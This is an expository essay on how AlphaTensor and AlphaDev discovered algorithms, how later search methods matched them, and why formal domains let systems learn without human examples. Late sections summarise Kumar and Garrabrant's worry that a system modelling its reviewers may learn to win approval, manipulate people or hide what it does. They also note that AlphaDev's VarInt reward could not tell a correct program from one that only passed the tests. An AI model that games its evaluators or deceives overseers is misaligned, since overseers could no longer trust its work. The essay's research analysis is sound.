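The basic move, a flip, changes two products that share a factor without affecting the result. In the schoolbook rule for 2×2 matrices, for example, a₁b₁ is added to c₁ and a₁b₂ to c₂. A flip replaces a₁b₁ in c₁ with a₁(b₁ + b₂). The second product, a₁b₂, is still added to c₂, but it is now also subtracted from c₁ to cancel the extra term. The algorithm remains correct and still has eight multiplications.

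Flips can set up a reduction. Suppose that, after many flips, an algorithm computes a₁b₁, a₁b₂ and a₁(b₁ + b₂) separately. The third product is the sum of the first two, so the algorithm can skip that multiplication. In the simplest case, two terms multiply the same combination of a's by the same combination of b's, so they merge into one.

The flip graph is the network of all correct algorithms for one format, linked by flips and reductions. For 2×2 matrices modulo 2, Strassen's algorithm is eight steps from the schoolbook rule. For 3×3 matrices, Kauers and Moosbauer found nearly 600,000 algorithms four steps from the schoolbook rule, none of which allowed a reduction. Yet when their program chose flips at random for up to ten million steps, more than 95 per cent of the walks reached 23 multiplications, the best known number. The program had no measure of progress; it moved at random among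 algorithms with the same number of multiplications and took a reduction whenever it found one.

For larger formats, they kept a pool of 20,000 algorithms at each length and started new walks from random members of the pool. They worked modulo 2, where factors have fewer possible values and so coincide more often, then tried to convert the results to ordinary arithmetic. Starting from the schoolbook rule, they matched the best known number of multiplications for every format with dimensions up to five except one. The matches include AlphaTensor's 47 for 4×4 matrices modulo 2 and its 76 for 4×5 by 5×5 in ordinary arithmetic. For 4×4 by 4×5, they beat AlphaTensor's 63 with 60 modulo 2 and 62 in ordinary arithmetic.

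The exception was 5×5 matrices modulo 2, where AlphaTensor had found an algorithm with 96 multiplications. Walks starting from the schoolbook rule only got down to 97. When Kauers and Moosbauer started from AlphaTensor's algorithm instead, they reached 95 within seconds.

### Faster walks and added rules

Later researchers improved the method with further moves and restrictions. A "plus" move splits one product into two, which temporarily lengthens the algorithm but lets a walk escape a dead end. Medley and colleagues proved that, modulo 2, flips and plus moves alone can turn any correct algorithm for square matrices of a given size into any other. A long enough walk starting from the schoolbook rule could therefore reach the best algorithm, although the proof does not establish how long that would take.

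Their program runs on a single graphics processor and takes more than a billion steps a second. In ten runs from the 4×4 schoolbook rule, it found an algorithm with 47 multiplications every time, after 40 seconds on average. AlphaTensor trained for a week on 64 TPUs, according to Deza, Liu and Khalil, but it was working on many formats and used older hardware. The walk succeeds by examining tens of billions of algorithms, and it does less well when the space is larger. For 5×5 matrices, runs started from the schoolbook rule's 125 multiplications and reached about 108 on average after five minutes, well above the record of 93.

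These searches contain human choices too. Medley and colleagues had to tune how persistently their program looks for a flip before trying a plus move, and the best setting varied with matrix size. With the lowest setting, the search failed on every task they tried. Jakob Moosbauer and Michael Poole found the 5×5 record by restricting their search to symmetric algorithms, which shrinks the search space but excludes all other algorithms. *Fast Matrix Multiplication in Small Formats* (2026) reports a rule of thumb, drawn from watching searches run, that an algorithm with many pairs of products that share a factor is probably far from optimal and worth more computing time. AlphaTensor's value estimate does a similar job, but its network learned from examples and games how to judge positions.

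Perminov (2026), in *Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product*, used a laptop and a desktop computer to extend the search to 680 formats with dimensions up to 16. His program can add or remove a row or column, so an improvement in one format can lead to an improvement in another. He improved 207 of his previous figures, about nine-tenths of them by combining smaller algorithms rather than by walking the flip graph. For 9×9 matrices, one new result uses 486 multiplications, compared with 498 from AlphaTensor's schemes.

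### Constraint programming

Another approach treats the algorithm's coefficients as unknowns in a set of equations. Deza, Liu and Khalil (2023), in *Fast Matrix Multiplication Without Tears*, used the same tensor as AlphaTensor and restricted every coefficient to −1, 0 or 1. Each cell of the tensor gives one equation, which requires the rank-one terms to add up to that cell's value. Multiplying 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications gives 84 unknowns and 64 equations, and multiplying 3×3 matrices with 23 gives 621 unknowns and 729 equations.

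A constraint solver chooses values for some unknowns, works out what they imply for the others, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. If it exhausts every possibility, this proves that no algorithm of the given length exists with the allowed coefficients. Neither AlphaTensor nor a random walk can prove this. To shrink the search, Deza and colleagues fixed the order of the terms and the sign of the first nonzero coefficient in certain lists, much as AlphaTensor's designers used a standard form for moves. They also required every product to contribute to the answer.

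The solver found algorithms for formats up to 3×3, including a 3×3 algorithm with the familiar 23 multiplications. It could not determine whether 22 or fewer are enough. The published experiments stop at 3×3, whereas AlphaTensor handled 5×5 matrices. Deza and colleagues also describe an attempt by other researchers to use general planning programs in a state space similar to AlphaTensor's. Those programs failed to find even Strassen's algorithm for 2×2 matrices.

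### The records in 2026

No one method holds all the records for the formats on which AlphaTensor made its name.

| Format | Arithmetic | AlphaTensor | Best known | Where the best result comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | Ordinary | 49 | 48 | AlphaEvolve with complex numbers, then Dumas and colleagues with rational ones |
| 4×4 | Modulo 2 | 47 | 47 | AlphaTensor |
| 4×5 by 5×5 | Ordinary | 76 | 76 | AlphaTensor |
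| 4×5 by 5×5 | Modulo 2 | 76 | 73 | Flip graphs |
| 5×5 | Ordinary | 98 | 93 | Flip graphs restricted to symmetric algorithms |
| 5×5 | Modulo 2 | 96 | 93 | Flip graphs restricted to symmetric algorithms |

In ordinary arithmetic, *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) still uses 48 multiplications. Medley and colleagues treat 47 and 93 as the records modulo 2 in September 2026. For 4×5 by 5×5, the University of Lille's *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm*, an entry in an online catalogue of records, credits the 76 to AlphaTensor. Perminov lists the 73 among results modulo 2 that do not convert to ordinary arithmetic. Kauers and Moosbauer tested more than 100,000 algorithms that use 47 multiplications, and none of those converts either.

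Since 1976, no method has improved on 23 multiplications for 3×3 matrices. Researchers are still reducing the number of additions, as in *51 Additions per Recursive Step for Rank-23 3×3 Matrix Multiplication* (2026), which also cites a September 2026 proof that at least 21 multiplications are needed modulo 2.

### Formulation or learning

These results make a good case that AlphaTensor and AlphaDev succeeded mostly because of how people formulated the problems. Once matrix multiplication is described as a tensor to decompose, or sorting as a table of orderings that a program must sort, programs that learn nothing can match most of what the learning systems found, often in a tiny fraction of the time. A random walk reaches AlphaTensor's most famous result in under a minute, and a laptop finds a sorting program as short as AlphaDev's in a tenth of a second. On this view, reinforcement learning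 was one of several search methods that could have found these results, and it used a lot of computation.

The failures count against the simplest version of this argument. The planners had roughly AlphaTensor's state space and the solvers had roughly AlphaDev's instructions, yet they made almost no progress. The tensor description of matrix multiplication was also decades old by 2022. The successful searches also had a good way of moving through the space or of judging progress in it. People supplied this in the flip graph and in the count of remaining orders, whereas AlphaTensor and AlphaDev learned much of it. A flip graph is arguably a better formulation than TensorGame, since every position in it is a correct algorithm, but then the credit belongs to the flip graph rather than to the formulation AlphaTensor's designers chose.

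Defenders of learning can point out that the later researchers knew a better answer existed. Before October 2022, nobody knew that 4×4 matrices could be multiplied with fewer than 49 multiplications in any arithmetic where the method works on blocks. Knowing this was possible probably influenced which problems people worked on and how long they persisted, but it cannot explain the results themselves, because a random flip does not depend on the record. Nor did anybody know in advance that 60 multiplications would be enough for 4×4 by 4×5, or that four numbers could not be sorted in fewer than 20 instructions.

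Some of the later results started from AlphaTensor's output. For 5×5 matrices modulo 2, flip-graph walks reached 95 multiplications from AlphaTensor's algorithm but only 97 from the schoolbook rule, which shows that AlphaTensor had reached a region the early walks could not find. For 4×4 matrices, however, flip graphs reach 47 from the schoolbook rule, so the objection that search relied on AlphaTensor's output applies to only a small part of AlphaTensor's record.

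The strongest reply is that people designed the successful heuristics by hand for one problem. Counting the orders that remain is useful only for sorting, while AlphaDev also worked on decoding numbers and on a competitive programming task. Flip graphs are less narrow. *Flip Graphs for Polynomial Multiplication* (Chen and Kauers, 2025) applied them to multiplying polynomials and recovered Karatsuba's algorithm, a classic shortcut. They still require a problem that can be written as a sum of rank-one tensors, but so does AlphaTensor. AlphaTensor's learning also depended on human design, since it saved no multiplications on 4×4 matrices without the synthetic demonstrations.

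Learning has a clearer advantage when the goal is hard to write down. Flip-graph searches minimise the number of multiplications, and Medley and colleagues leave searching for speed on particular hardware to future work. Ullrich and Hack could time every shortest program for sorting three numbers, but for four numbers there were more than two million even after pruning. So they timed 4,000, chosen partly with a hand-written score that counts a move as 1, a compare as 2 and a conditional move as 4. AlphaDev's designers did not have to guess such weights, because they trained the network to predict running time from measurements.

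## Why formal domains allow learning without human examples

Human examples can help a learning program in two ways. They show it what a good answer looks like, and they give it something to imitate before it can find good answers itself. The main versions of AlphaTensor and AlphaDev had no human examples. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, attribute the power of such systems to "their ability to interact at scale with a verifiable environment". Matrix multiplication and sorting provide such environments because they are formal domains, in which exact rules determine which moves are legal and which answers are correct. The argument that such domains make human examples unnecessary has four premises:

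1. People can state the task completely.
2. A computer can simulate every move exactly.
3. A computer can check success cheaply.
4. A computer can generate practice problems without people.

If these premises are true, a program can propose answers, find out which are right and learn from the results for as long as it has computing power. They do not guarantee that the learning will work. Without its synthetic demonstrations, AlphaTensor had the same rules and test for success as the full system, but it saved no multiplications on 4×4 matrices.

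### Stating and simulating the task

TensorGame's starting tensor fully specifies the task, since its entries determine the product of any two matrices of the given size. Sorting is just as easy to specify. The output must contain the same numbers as the input, in increasing order.

Both statements define when an algorithm is correct but not how good it is. To complete the task, the designers had to choose a measure of quality, such as the number of multiplications or the running time. Fawzi and colleagues mention numerical stability and energy use as measures that later work could optimise.

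Both games are easy to simulate exactly. A TensorGame move subtracts whole numbers, and an AssemblyGame instruction always has the same effect on the same registers and memory. When the tree search simulates a move, it therefore gets the same position that the real move would produce. Many copies of the game can also run at once. Programs called actors play these games and send the results to the network for training. AlphaTensor used 1,600 actors, and AlphaDev used up to 512.

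The search does not need exact simulation. AlphaDev-M, the variant used for sorting six to eight numbers, searched with learned predictions of what its moves would do. But the game still ran the programs AlphaDev-M wrote, so prediction errors could misdirect the search but could not make a wrong program count as correct.

### Why an empty board is a proof

Throughout a game of TensorGame, the following equation stays true:

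original tensor = current board + all the rank-one tensors subtracted so far.

In AlphaTensor's game, the tensor on the board plus the tensors already subtracted always equals the original tensor. This is true at the start, when the player has subtracted nothing, and it stays true because each move takes a rank-one tensor off the board and adds it to the subtracted ones. When the board reaches zero, the subtracted tensors add up to the original, so they give a correct algorithm for every pair of matrices of that size. A finished game is therefore a proof that the algorithm is correct, and checking it only requires confirming that every cell is zero.

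Testing an algorithm on well-chosen examples can also show that it is correct for all matrices. For 2×2 matrices, one such set of examples is the 16 pairs in which each matrix contains a single 1 and three zeros. If the 1s are in positions aᵢ and bⱼ, the algorithm's output gives cells (i, j, 1) to (i, j, 4) of the tensor it represents. The 16 pairs together give all 64 cells, so an algorithm of TensorGame's form that passes these tests is correct for all 2×2 matrices. An arbitrary program could pass them and still fail on other matrices.

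The proof also depends on exact arithmetic. Some older methods adjust fractional coefficients until the rank-one tensors add up to nearly the right total. Fawzi and colleagues note that the resulting algorithms are inexact, and that making them exact for large tensors often takes a lot of human expertise. Some tensors can be approximated arbitrarily well with fewer terms than an exact decomposition needs, so a tiny remainder does not show that an exact solution is close. AlphaTensor avoids this problem by using whole numbers. Its solutions also work in any system that has the usual addition, subtraction and multiplication, including arithmetic modulo 2. A solution found modulo 2 may fail in ordinary arithmetic, because a board that is zero modulo 2 may actually contain a 2.

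Checking whether an algorithm is the best possible is much harder than checking whether it is correct. Neither game includes a test for optimality, so the agents could only compare their solutions with one another.

### Testing every ordering

AlphaDev's correctness check runs the program on examples, but for sorting a fixed number of items the examples can cover every case. A program made of moves, compares and conditional moves only copies numbers, and which copies it makes depends only on which numbers are larger, smaller or equal. It therefore treats 9, 2, 7 the same as 900, −5, 30, since both lists have the largest number first and the smallest second. One test list for each possible ordering is enough to prove that the program always works.

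The orderings have to include ties. Suppose a program fills the first place with A if A is less than B, and with B if A is greater than B. This works for any two different numbers, but if they are equal, neither move takes effect and the place stays unfilled. Three numbers have six orderings without ties, six in which exactly two of the numbers are equal and one in which all three are, for a total of 13. For N numbers, the total is

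Σ S(N, k) · k!, for k from 1 to N,

where S(N, k) is the number of ways to divide N items into k groups. The items in a group are equal, and k! counts the ways to arrange the groups from smallest to largest.

| Numbers to sort | Orderings without ties | Orderings with ties | Lists of zeros and ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 13 | 8 |
| 4 | 24 | 75 | 16 |
| 5 | 120 | 541 | 32 |
| 6 | 720 | 4,683 | 64 |
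| 7 | 5,040 | 47,293 | 128 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 545,835 | 256 |

AssemblyGame scores the program after every added instruction, so the time spent on testing adds up. Mankowitz and colleagues report that the 4,683 tests for sorting six numbers slowed training considerably and that larger sizes became intractable, even though sorting more numbers was still a formal task with an exact test.

Whether this testing proves a program correct also depends on which instructions the program may use. Neri's 15-instruction program for sorting three numbers uses arithmetic, so it can sort every ordering of positive numbers and still misplace a negative one.

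### The zero-one principle

The last column of the table comes from the zero-one principle, a classic result about sorting networks. If a network correctly sorts every list of zeros and ones, it correctly sorts every list of numbers.

To see why, suppose a network fails on some list and puts a 7 before a 2. We then replace every input number that is at least 7 with 1 and every other number with 0. This can make different numbers equal, but it never reverses their order, so every comparator produces the same result as before, with each number replaced by its 0 or 1. The output now has a 1 where the 7 was and a 0 where the 2 was, so the network also fails on a list of zeros and ones. A network that sorts all such lists therefore sorts every list.

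The zero-one principle would make testing much faster, but its proof relies on comparators, and AlphaDev's programs need not consist of them. When a comparator finds two equal numbers, swapping them makes no difference. But an assembly program can compare two numbers and then copy a third depending on the result, so how it treats equal numbers can affect its output.

Mankowitz and colleagues show that a program can sort every list of zeros and ones and still fail on other numbers. Their example, a 26-instruction program for sorting four numbers, fails on 4, 3, 2, 1. To choose which number to put first, it compares the third number with the larger of the second and fourth. If the third is smaller, the program puts it first. Otherwise, it puts the smallest of the other three first.

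This rule always works for lists of zeros and ones, because a third number that is smaller than another must be 0, the smallest possible value. But in the list 4, 3, 2, 1, the third number is 2, which is smaller than 3, so the program puts 2 first even though the list contains a 1. The output is 2, 2, 3, 4, which loses the 1. Replacing every number that is at least 2 with a 1, and the rest with a 0, hides the mistake. The input becomes 1, 1, 1, 0, so the program compares 1 with 1 instead of 2 with 3, takes the other option and correctly puts the 0 first.

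### Restricting the moves to restore the principle

Mankowitz and colleagues proved that the principle holds again if conditional moves meet a further condition. Whenever turning the last comparison into a tie would change whether a conditional move takes effect, the value the move would copy and the value it would overwrite must both lie between the two numbers compared. If replacing the numbers with zeros and ones then makes the compared numbers equal, everything between them becomes equal too, so it no longer matters whether the program makes the move. The 26-instruction program breaks this condition when it compares 2 with 3 and the value it might copy is 1.

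Checking the condition directly would require running the program on all the original test lists, which would save no computation. The team therefore proved a second theorem with a stricter condition that needs only lists of zeros and ones. When a comparison on one of these lists ends in a tie, any conditional move before the next comparison must have both the value it would copy and the value it would overwrite equal to the tied numbers. The game can check this as the agent builds the program and disallow any conditional move that fails. With this rule, the team went from sorting six numbers to sorting eight on a similar computing budget.

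The stricter rule also excludes some correct programs, including one that uses the swap move. In the version the paper explains, the program compares B with M, the smaller of A and C, and may then write B over A. If A is 1 and the others are 0, then B and M tie at 0, but the move would overwrite a 1, so the rule forbids it. The move satisfies the first theorem's condition and the program sorts correctly, so only the testing shortcut rules it out.

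For three numbers, the rule would not have made the shortest program any longer, because a slightly different program in the paper's supplement obeys the rule and also has 17 instructions. It is unknown whether the rule made the programs longer for six to eight numbers, where the team used it. Mankowitz and colleagues acknowledge "the potential suboptimality that it could introduce".

This part of AlphaDev's success came from human mathematics. The researchers knew the zero-one principle, found that it did not apply to their programs, and worked out how to restrict the game so that it would. The agent could not have learned to do this by playing AssemblyGame, because it could not change how the game tested its programs. The restriction made it practical to check programs, but it may have ruled out better ones.

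### Practice problems

AlphaTensor closely fits the premise about practice problems, because a program generated its synthetic demonstrations. Their solutions were certain to be correct because the terms in each one summed exactly to the given tensor, which is also why a finished game proves that its decomposition is correct.

AlphaDev trained on one task at a time by attempting it repeatedly, so it did not need a supply of new problems. People did not have to write the tests either, because a computer can list every ordering of three numbers and the correct output for each. AlphaDev-M is the exception because it also learned from correct sorting programs.

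### Where the checks are weaker

Both teams had to measure a program's speed because it does not follow from the rules of either game. For AlphaDev, repeated timings on several machines reduced the noise but could not remove it. In the final tests of the new C++ routines, reported in the supplement, "sorting" a list of one number took 3.95 per cent longer with the new code than with the old on an ARM processor, and 7.11 per cent less time on an Intel processor. Both differences were highly significant in the statistical test, but Mankowitz and colleagues attribute the slowdown to noise because the program simply ends when there is only one number. A measured speed-up may not carry over to another machine, unlike a proof that a program sorts correctly, which holds on any processor that follows the rules.

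The premise about checking is weaker still for VarInt, a routine that AlphaDev optimised for Protocol Buffers, Google's format for storing and sending data. The format divides a number into groups of seven bits and puts each group in a byte, starting with the lowest. The first bit of each byte shows whether another byte follows. The number 300, for example, becomes

10101100 00000010.

To decode it, a program drops the first bit of each byte, reverses the order of the two groups and joins them to get 0000010 0101100, which is 300 in binary.

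Programs usually need one instruction to test the first bit and another to clear it. AlphaDev found a way to do both with one subtraction. Subtracting 128 from the example's first byte, 172, leaves 44. This clears the bit, and the processor records at the same time whether the bit was set. AlphaDev's routine was about three times as fast as the human benchmark on single values.

The team judged correctness on 80 inputs that "cover common protobuf use cases", but the routine has to handle inputs of up to five bytes, and there are about a trillion five-byte sequences. The argument from orderings does not apply because the program does arithmetic on the bits, so two numbers can take different paths through it for reasons unrelated to which is larger. Unlike passing the tests for fixed-length sorting, passing these 80 does not prove that the routine is correct for every input. The agent's reward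 also came from the same 80 inputs, so a program that handled them but failed on others would have scored as well as a correct one.

AlphaDev's other task outside sorting, a competitive programming problem called Buttons, did have an exhaustive set of tests. Mankowitz and colleagues also suggest that the method could design hash functions, which turn data into short codes. A good hash function rarely gives two different items the same code, so the agent could try to reduce these collisions. Its score would then depend on which items the team chose to test, and there would be no single correct output to check.

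### A task that nobody can state completely

Designing a mass transit system for a new city is a task that does not meet these premises. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant imagined asking an advanced AI system to do this in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019).

Nobody can write down everything that makes a transit system good. Cost and travel time are easy to include, but residents also care about noise, safety and which neighbourhoods get a station, and they disagree about how much each matters. A simulation would have to rely on guesses about how people will travel once the system exists. Before construction, people can check the plan only by studying it and the arguments for it. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest trying the AI system on invented cities first. A computer could generate thousands of these cities, but not the right design for each one. AlphaTensor's program could produce a solution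 along with each problem because it built the tensor from known pieces.

Human judgement can fill all these gaps, so systems for such tasks usually learn from what people write, choose or approve of. Without human data, these systems would lose their main source of information about what counts as success.

### Formal systems that do use human data

A system that works in a formal domain may still learn from human data. AlphaProof, the DeepMind system that Hubert and colleagues describe, searches for mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language that can check them. A position in its game lists the known facts and the goals still to prove. A move is a short command, called a tactic, that takes the proof one step further and carries a one-point penalty. Lean carries out each move exactly and checks the finished proof, so AlphaProof meets the premises about simulation and checking as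 fully as AlphaTensor does.

Practice problems were harder to get for theorem proving than for chess. Every game of chess starts from the same position, and a program can reach all the other positions by playing. Hubert and colleagues explain that theorem proving has no such starting position, so the system needed a large and varied collection of statements to prove, and people supplied most of the raw material for it.

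| Part of AlphaProof's training | Human data |
|---|---|
| General preparation | About 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of public code and mathematics |
| Learning Lean by imitation | About 300,000 steps from proofs that people wrote |
| Problems for reinforcement learning | About a million problems in ordinary language, which a language model turned into 80 million Lean statements |
| Training the language model to translate | About 2,500 problems that experts first translated by hand |

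Even during reinforcement learning, a tenth of each training batch came from the human-written proofs.

An inaccurate translation could still be useful practice, because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove it and Lean could check the result either way. But Lean cannot check whether a statement means the same as the original problem. On 50 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, experts judged 60 per cent of the final translator's single attempts to be correct. Experts therefore wrote the Lean statements by hand when AlphaProof tackled the 2024 competition. A matrix multiplication task does not need translating, because the designers can calculate its tensor directly from the definition.

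Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, went further and had the system invent its own problems. A single language model both proposes and solves small programming tasks. Each task involves a program, an input and an output, and the model has to work out one of these from the others. The programming language Python runs the code, which settles whether an answer is right. If the model solves a task in a fraction r of its attempts, the reward for proposing that task is

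1 − r, or 0 if r is 0 or 1.

A task gets a reward of 0.75 if the model solves it in two of eight attempts, and zero if the model always or never solves it. The reward therefore favours tasks that are difficult but possible, without anyone having to choose them.

The resulting model scored 1.8 points higher on a combined measure of mathematics and coding than the best earlier models of this type, which had trained on tens of thousands of human-selected examples. But the paper's "zero data" claims cover only this stage of training. The models were versions of Qwen and Llama, which had already learned from large amounts of human text, as had the language models in AlphaEvolve.

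The starting model affected the results. Of two models with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), the one specialised in code gained 15.2 points in mathematics and the general one gained 10.9. Larger models also gained more. Zhao and colleagues suggest that coding ability may amplify what a model gains from this training. If so, part of the improvement depended on what the model had already learned from code that people wrote.

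AlphaTensor and AlphaDev began with random networks, without early training on text. This was possible partly because each worked on a narrow family of problems. AlphaProof had to deal with many branches of mathematics, and Hubert and colleagues call its early training on text "an essential foundation" for learning from the much smaller collection of formal proofs.

### Knowledge from people and knowledge about people

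People can supply knowledge that is not about people. Strassen's algorithm is a fact about matrices, even though a person discovered it. If AlphaTensor had been given the algorithm, it would no longer have been true that the system started without known algorithms, but the network would have learned nothing about what Strassen believed or wanted. The original AlphaGo's network, by contrast, learned from human games to predict what strong players would do. It therefore contained a human model, meaning a representation of what people believe, want or do, though one limited to their moves in Go.

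Kumar and Garrabrant argue for caution about using models of humans in artificial general intelligence. Their first reason is that such models make a system's work harder to audit. Suppose reviewers like a transit design. If the system that produced it models transport in detail but people very little, the design probably looks good because it is good. If the system has also learned what reviewers approve of, the design may be better at winning approval than at moving passengers. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares by studying past tests, whose score is a weaker measure of how well the student knows the subject.

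Modeling humans could also make programming mistakes more dangerous. A system that understood human preferences but had a sign error might work directly against them. The same error in a puzzle-solving system would be less likely to produce the worst outcomes. A good model of human psychology would also make it easier for a faulty system to manipulate people or hide what it was doing. And if a system cared about human values, outsiders could try to control it by threatening the things people value.

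Their last two reasons are more speculative. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might be able to suffer. Because people pursue goals, a system that models them might also develop parts that pursue goals of their own, although Kumar and Garrabrant think the added risk is small.

They do not consider the case for avoiding models of humans decisive. A system without such models might be less capable, and it is hard to tell it what people want from it. Avoiding these models could also weaken human oversight, because a system that learns from people's judgements of its reasoning will learn something about those people.

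AlphaTensor and AlphaDev contained very little information of this kind.

| What people built in | Information about human beliefs or behaviour |
|---|---|
| AlphaTensor's moves and synthetic demonstrations | At most a hint of the coefficients in known algorithms |
| AlphaTensor's rewards, coordinate changes and network | None |
| AlphaDev's selection of instructions | A trace of how programmers write sorting code |
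| AlphaDev's tests for fixed-length sorting | None, since they cover every ordering |
| Measured running times | None, since they depend on machines and compilers |
| AlphaDev-M's demonstrations | Possibly programs that people wrote |
| The 80 inputs for VarInt | Which kinds of data people commonly store and send |
| The choice of problems | Which calculations people want to speed up |

The last row is an example of what Kumar and Garrabrant call implicit human models. They point out that even abstract tasks reveal a little about the people who chose them. But an agent could not use anything in the table to predict what a particular person would think or do. The VarInt inputs come closest to describing human behaviour, but they are only encoded numbers.

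The concern about audits hardly arises for AlphaTensor's correctness, because the only test is whether the remaining tensor is zero, and an agent cannot learn to make a wrong algorithm pass it. AlphaDev's VarInt task shows that an audit can lack independence even when the agent has no model of humans. AlphaDev had no information about its reviewers, but it trained on the same 80 inputs that the team used to judge correctness.

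Training in a formal domain also does not remove human models that a system acquired earlier. Zhao and colleagues trained one version of their system from a Llama model, using only programming tasks that the model set for itself. They report that this version occasionally produced "concerning chains of thought" and call for further work on safety in this kind of training.
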